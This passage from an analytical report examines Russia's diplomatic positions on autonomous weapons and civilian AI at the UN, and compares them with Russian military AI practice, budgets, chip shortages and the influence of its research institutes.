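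But their presence is useful only if they might agree to something. Five of 177 countries voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, and in Geneva a single objection would have been enough to block it. If Russia uses its veto again in 2028, it will give the majority a strong reason to move the subject to another forum, which its delegate said in 2023 he wanted to prevent. A treaty written there would probably also be stricter than one Russia had helped write.

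### A Russian resolution on civilian AI

On 25 November Moscow time, four days after the Geneva conference ended, the General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. It affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development, including a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. *Kommersant* reported that the draft excluded military uses and that the full Assembly would consider it in December.

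The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. *Kommersant* reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports 47. The higher figure is more likely because it brings the total to 183 countries, the same number that voted on a draft about sand and dust storms that the committee also approved.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictation from a few countries and corporations. According to Vesti, the drafters stressed that AI must not become the monopoly of chosen states or companies. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the EU said the draft was an attempt to influence another UN process before the substantive discussions had begun.

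Russia's positions on the two subjects are almost mirror images:

| Question | Autonomous weapons | Civilian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Should the General Assembly take up the subject? | No, it belongs in the Geneva group | Yes |
| Is a majority enough? | No, decisions need consensus | Yes, even 79 to 57 |
| How much attention do human rights deserve? | Less than the 2023 draft gave them | Protection throughout an AI system's life |
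| Does a new text interfere with existing talks? | Yes, Russia complained | No, Russia replied to Western complaints |

Western governments also switched sides on some of these questions. Britain said the vote on the Russian draft showed a lack of consensus, but most Western governments had supported proposals on autonomous weapons that also lacked consensus. The 79 to 57 vote on the Russian draft was much more divided, though, than the 164 to 5 vote on autonomous weapons.

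A Russian diplomat could defend the contrast by saying that weapons and economic development are different subjects, and that specialists should handle the weapons. This is partly fair. Saying that the Russian draft is only a recommendation would not work as a defence, because the resolutions that Russia opposed on autonomous weapons and military AI were recommendations too.

Russia does support binding rules for some other weapons. It promotes a treaty against weapons in space, and in November 2025 the UN disarmament committee approved its resolution against being the first to place them there, by 121 votes to 52. France, Britain and the United States replied that the proposed treaty neither defined a space weapon nor provided a way to verify compliance, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia raises a similar objection about definitions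 in discussions of military AI. Both sides evidently treat missing definitions as a more serious problem when they oppose a treaty.

The simplest explanation is that Russia wants international rules where the United States is ahead, as it is in satellites and commercial AI. This does not fully explain Russia's position on autonomous weapons, since many Russian military writers also fear American superiority in military AI. If they are right, Moscow should welcome limits on American weapons. But it could not check whether Washington was obeying them, and it would have to give up weapons that it may want for its own war, while a resolution about civilian AI requires no comparable sacrifice.

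Mexico, one of the seven countries behind the treaty proposal in Geneva, voted for the Russian draft in New York. It asked only that governments respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the scientific panel and the global dialogue.

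## Do the stated positions match Russian practice?

Russian diplomats insist on consensus for decisions about autonomous weapons but accept a narrow majority for those about civilian AI, so their arguments are a poor guide to what Moscow believes. Speeches, budgets and equipment provide other evidence. On the whole, Russian military AI is more modest than the speeches suggest, and it depends heavily on foreign technology even though Russian policy is supposed to avoid that dependence.

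### How each government describes the other's AI

In 2023, the international security researchers Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto compared American and Russian official statements. They work from constructivism, a theory of international relations which holds that threats depend partly on how governments interpret one another. The theorist Alexander Wendt gave the example that 500 British nuclear weapons worry Washington less than five North Korean ones. Nadibaidze and Miotto argue that AI's effect on strategic stability is likewise partly "what states make of it".

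They collected American and Russian strategies, reports and speeches that mention "artificial intelligence". The American texts start in 2014, the Russian ones in 2017, and both end in February 2023. For Russia they searched the websites of the president, the government and the Defence Ministry, and the news agencies RIA Novosti, TASS and Interfax. They read the texts for what officials said about AI in world politics, military AI and strategic stability, and they quote typical statements rather than counting them.

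In the American texts, AI is mostly about staying ahead. Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, warned in 2014 that Russia and China were trying to close the technology gap. Under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, officials also began to describe a contest between democratic and authoritarian values, with China as the main rival.

Russian officials talk about catching up and about sovereignty. In December 2020 Vladimir Putin told the Security Council that "neutralizing threats" from AI in the world's leading armed forces was a very important and sensitive topic. After the 2022 sanctions, Dmitry Medvedev accused the West of imposing a technological blockade and luring away Russian specialists. Officials seldom criticize China's AI.

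Nadibaidze and Miotto conclude that each government portrays the other's AI as a threat. Officials on both sides worry less about technical faults, such as a program misreading a radar signal, than about how the other side intends to use AI. Each side cites the other's efforts as a reason for its own. The researchers recommend more openness and confidence-building measures but doubt that either is likely during the war in Ukraine.

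The evidence for what officials said is good, but public statements cannot show what the speakers believed. A Russian minister who privately thought American AI was useless might still call it a threat to win money for his own programme. Nor can public statements establish that one side's words caused the other side's policy. Showing that would require finding a case in which an American statement led Moscow to start or enlarge a particular project, and ruling out that Moscow was simply following the technology.

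Their comparison also reveals little about strategic stability in the narrow sense, because few of the remarks they quote concern a first strike.

### Large plans and shrinking budgets

In a chapter finished in early 2024, Katarzyna Zysk of the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies describes a Russian defence AI system that the state runs from the top. A Defence Ministry directorate created in 2013 coordinates research and looks out for foreign technologies that could threaten Russia. By September 2022 it had worked on more than 500 projects, and it planned to complete 222 of them that year. The system also includes the ERA technology park, a foundation for risky research, state arms companies and more than 150 outside enterprises and institutes.

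The priorities are command systems and uncrewed vehicles. Russia had more than 100 types of uncrewed vehicle at some stage of development. In nuclear forces, designers want AI to speed up assessments and help weapons get through missile defences. Zysk lists guiding the Sarmat and Kinzhal missiles among the planned uses.

She finds that Russian defence AI is at an early stage and consists mostly of upgrades to older systems. Russia is stronger in rule-based automation, a field it inherited from the Soviet Union, than in software that learns. The P-700 Granit anti-ship missile already carried an onboard computer with rule-based algorithms in 1983.

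Money is one obstacle. Zysk cites the government's plans for civilian AI, which officials revised sharply downwards in December 2022:

| Billion roubles | 2019 plan, to 2024 | 2022 plan, to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| State funding | 56.8 | 24.6 |
| Funding from outside the budget | 334 | 111 |
| Expected Russian market for AI-based technology | 160 | 14 |

Planned state funding fell from roughly 14 billion roubles a year under the first plan, which covered four years, to 3.5 billion a year under the second, which covered about seven. Meanwhile, Putin told an AI conference that he wanted the technology in every national development project.

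Zysk also describes corruption, weak protection for inventors and a lack of competition. German Gref, the head of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, said in 2022 that there is no innovation without competition. A shortage of skilled people makes these problems worse. Fewer than 1 percent of Russian graduates had a degree in computing, communications or a similar field, and many specialists left after the mobilization of September 2022.

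Her main difficulty is that Russia does not publish what it spends on military AI. Civilian budgets are an imperfect substitute, because the ministry could have protected its own projects while others lost funding. Much of the other evidence comes from officials, state media and manufacturers, who have reasons to exaggerate. A count of 500 projects, for instance, does not show how many of them work.

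### What the war changed

Kateryna Bondar's paper for CSIS covers actual use in more detail. She read Russian military journals and official statements, and followed more than 150 Telegram channels and groups where engineers and volunteers discuss software for the front.

The Defence Ministry had spent about two decades on a single automated system to link every sensor, commander and weapon. It wrote detailed standards and moved its computers from Windows to a Russian version of Linux. But the part for troops in the field, which was in production by 2018, had unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. Bondar blames organisation more than technology. For example, the ministry's institutes still used paper questionnaires to find out what a new program should do.

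Russian soldiers in Ukraine meanwhile made do with civilian software. They planned strikes with AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, until someone circulated a copy containing spyware. They shared drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers, which Russia banned in 2024.

Two programs, Glaz and Groza, replaced some of these improvised tools. A drone operator puts a crosshair on the target and clicks. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which calculates how to aim the gun. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the spot and Groza corrects the aim. Bondar writes that this cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. The programs mostly do arithmetic with stored firing tables, so they hardly count as AI under Burenok's strict definition.

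Bondar cites a senior officer who says drones carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions and hit about 300 targets a day. These figures explain the change of priorities, but they do not measure the use of AI, because people still steer most of the drones. In early 2025 Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. That summer the ministry began building a database of drone strikes, partly to train AI.

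Russian specialists also rate their own progress on a scale of technological readiness from 1 (basic research) to 9 (a system proven in use). They put the analysis of images, sound and other sensor data at 6 to 9, and the analysis of text at 1 to 3. If they are right, software that recognises a missile launcher is much closer to service than software that reads reports and advises a general. Stefanovich's worry about officers relying on a machine's conclusions would then be mostly about the future.

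The low rating for text may not last. Bondar expects the military to adapt commercial language models. Commanders have a strong reason to want them, because paperwork takes more than 55 percent of the time they spend planning and running missions.

Her sources include volunteers on Telegram, who talk about their own products and are more likely to announce a success than a failure. Missile officers do not discuss launch procedures on Telegram, so her findings about artillery provide little evidence about nuclear command. The readiness ratings are also Russian self-assessments.

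The evidence helps test one official promise. In 2022 Russian diplomats told the Geneva expert group that losing meaningful human control over autonomous weapons would be unacceptable, but they objected to attempts to define such control. Russian manufacturers have advertised drones that find and attack targets on their own, including the Lancet-3, but Bondar describes Russian forces as relying on human control with limited autonomy. Practice is therefore closer to the diplomats' statement than to the advertisements, though perhaps only because the technology isn't ready.

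### Chips, engineers and China

Russian practice departs most from the stated position on using domestic AI. The Defence Ministry's unpublished 2022 concept for military AI calls for "the predominant use of domestic AI technologies", according to a Russian government paper that Nadibaidze and Miotto quote.

Russia makes no advanced chips, and sanctions have stopped its direct imports of American ones, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Its supercomputers use older Nvidia chips. Moscow State University opened a supercomputer for training AI in August 2023, so Reuters is not quite right to date these machines to before the war. At Sberbank's AI conference in November 2026, Putin named electricity, power grids and complex components as bottlenecks.

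Russian companies are unusually frank about the resulting lag. Gref said in September that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the lag would persist, the radio station Govorit Moskva reported. His colleague Anton Frolov told Vesti in October that Russian models were about 12 months behind the best American ones, mainly for lack of chips. He called this "not fatal" and argued that following others saves money. Both men work for Sberbank, which sells its own model, so they have no reason to overstate the gap. Participants at a security conference in September expected the gap to grow, according to Business FM.

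The day after Gref spoke, *Vedomosti* quoted Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as saying, by contrast, that Russian models compete with foreign ones and surpass them in some areas. Both statements can be true if the areas are narrow. But CNews reported that in October a government working group proposed allowing foreign graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, in state systems and critical infrastructure because Russia had none of its own. RB.ru described the permission as temporary and subject to security requirements.

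Unofficial imports also seem to be falling. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) ("Russian business is looking for new supply channels for GPU servers") cites figures from Kodik showing a sharp fall in deliveries of AI servers. These figures are rough at best, because grey-market importers avoid leaving records.

China is the obvious alternative supplier. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026) ("Russia is looking for a replacement for Nvidia") describes a "microchip hunger" among Russian companies and compares Chinese processors that might relieve it. Russian statements about China's AI have been friendly, but Russia has not yet obtained China's best chips. Gref went to China in May to ask for them, but a person who knew about the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

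A new decree lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Putin signed it after Ukrainian drones attacked data centres and supercomputers in Russia. Kazakhstan, where a large bank has ordered the latest Nvidia chips, would be convenient for civilian work, but the General Staff seems very unlikely to run command software there.

Dependence on foreign models is less of a problem for Moscow. According to Bondar, Russian developers adapt French, American and Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, including Mistral, Llama and Qwen, and run them on their own computers. Suppliers cannot take back copies that developers have already downloaded, but they could have hidden flaws in them, the kind of risk Karasev warned about in nuclear command systems.

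The shortage of skilled staff is also uneven. Bondar finds that the ministry's old research institutes lack modern software engineers, but volunteers and private developers have written useful programs quickly. Russia evidently still has skilled programmers, though few of them help design missile and warning systems.

AI may still matter in Russian nuclear forces despite the chip shortage. Training a leading language model takes thousands of advanced chips, and searching a constant stream of satellite images for mobile missiles also takes a lot of computing. A small network that recognises a shape in a radar picture needs far less. One Russian program for spotting ground targets from the air runs on the domestic Elbrus and NeuroMatrix processors. The shortage therefore limits Russia's ability to search for American forces more than its ability to put simple AI into a missile or a warning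 radar.

### Do the institutes shape policy?

The institutes consult for the government and sometimes meet on its premises, but this access is weak evidence of influence. Officials may invite experts to get their advice, to test a decision already made, or to have someone respectable defend it.

Good evidence that an institute influenced policy would be a draft that officials copied, minutes showing why they changed their minds, or an official's account of where an idea came from. The next best evidence would be an unusual phrase or proposal that appeared first in an institute's paper and later in a government document, with no other likely source. The case would be stronger if the ministry had previously opposed the idea.

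Putin and Xi Jinping endorsed the broad sense of strategic stability in 2016, three years before Karaganov and Suslov published their version. In this case the idea went from the government to the scholars. Their tighter definition had no visible effect on the 2025 statement, which was even broader.

Karaganov has a stronger claim to have influenced nuclear doctrine. In 2023 he began arguing publicly that Russia should lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons. He put the idea to Putin that October at the Valdai Club's annual meeting, and Putin said he saw no need to change the doctrine. In June 2024 Karaganov moderated Putin's main session at the St Petersburg economic forum, and in November Putin approved a doctrine with looser conditions for nuclear use.

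At most, the record supports the claim that Karaganov made a change in Putin's position easier to discuss. Putin did change his position, and the order of events is consistent with Karaganov having influenced him. But Western governments were also giving Ukraine longer-range weapons during those months, and the wish to discourage this was a sufficient reason for the change. Putin also left out Karaganov's most distinctive proposal, a limited nuclear strike to restore fear of Russia.

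Sberbank has the best-documented outside influence on Russian AI policy. The bank helped draft Russia's first national AI strategy, which Putin signed in October 2019, and its chief executive, Herman Gref, led work on the plan to carry it out. There is no public record of IMEMO, the PIR Center or the Diplomatic Academy playing a comparable role.

Military scholars are closer to the people who buy weapons, but they do not obviously have more success. Puranen and Kukkola found that military scholars' debates do not entirely match what the ministry prepares for. While the journals discussed bloodless information wars, the armed forces kept buying weapons for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence.

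The Russian writing that Shakirov surveyed for the European Leadership Network in 2023 included warnings that drones with AI could attack nuclear forces. Two years later, Russian strategic bombers were parked in the open when Ukrainian drones attacked. The warnings may never have reached anyone with the authority to order hangars.

### Bargaining, weakness or fear

Moscow may be using AI as a bargaining chip, which would explain the gap between its stated positions and its practice. Russia refuses to discuss AI in nuclear command separately from the rest of strategic stability, which ties the subject to its older demands about missile defence. McDowell (2025), in *Stability by Any Other Name*, finds that a decade of Russian-American talks made little progress partly because the two governments disagreed about what to discuss. That disagreement gives Moscow a reason to withhold anything Washington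 wants.

But Russia would behave the same way if it sincerely believed these weapons were inseparable. In 2026 it also gave its assurance about human judgment in nuclear matters without getting anything visible in return, which would be unusual if it were bargaining. The bargaining explanation would be much stronger if Moscow offered a specific limit on AI in exchange for a specific limit on interceptors, but it has not publicly done so.

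Cut budgets, old chips and Sberbank's admissions make technological weakness the best-supported explanation. It explains why officials promise leadership in AI while the army adapts foreign models, and why the grand command system gave way to programs for aiming guns. It explains diplomacy less well, because a country that is behind may want rules to restrain the leader or may reject them so that it can catch up. According to Zysk, Russia's 2019 AI strategy leaned towards rejecting them, and the fear of falling behind is one reason Moscow avoids binding limits on autonomous weapons.

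Fear is harder to measure, and the best evidence of it is in the military journals, because officers who write in Russian for other officers have less reason to tailor what they say to Washington. Puranen and Kukkola identify seven assumptions that writers in these journals share, including that AI could make it possible to disarm Russia or destroy its leadership in a single blow, and that falling behind in AI would threaten Russia's sovereignty. These writers have an interest in larger research budgets, but the same fears recur across ten years of articles by many people.

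The government's actions fit the stated positions less well. Officials who really feared AI-guided attacks would have protected the bombers, and would probably have mentioned AI in the 2024 nuclear doctrine. Russian leaders probably do fear a disarming strike, but AI seems to be only a minor part of that fear so far.

That could change if they lost confidence in Russia's ability to retaliate, which is when Horowitz expects nuclear powers to take more risks with AI. The Poseidon drone is only weak evidence of such a change, because Russia also had an older reason to build it, to get around American missile defences.
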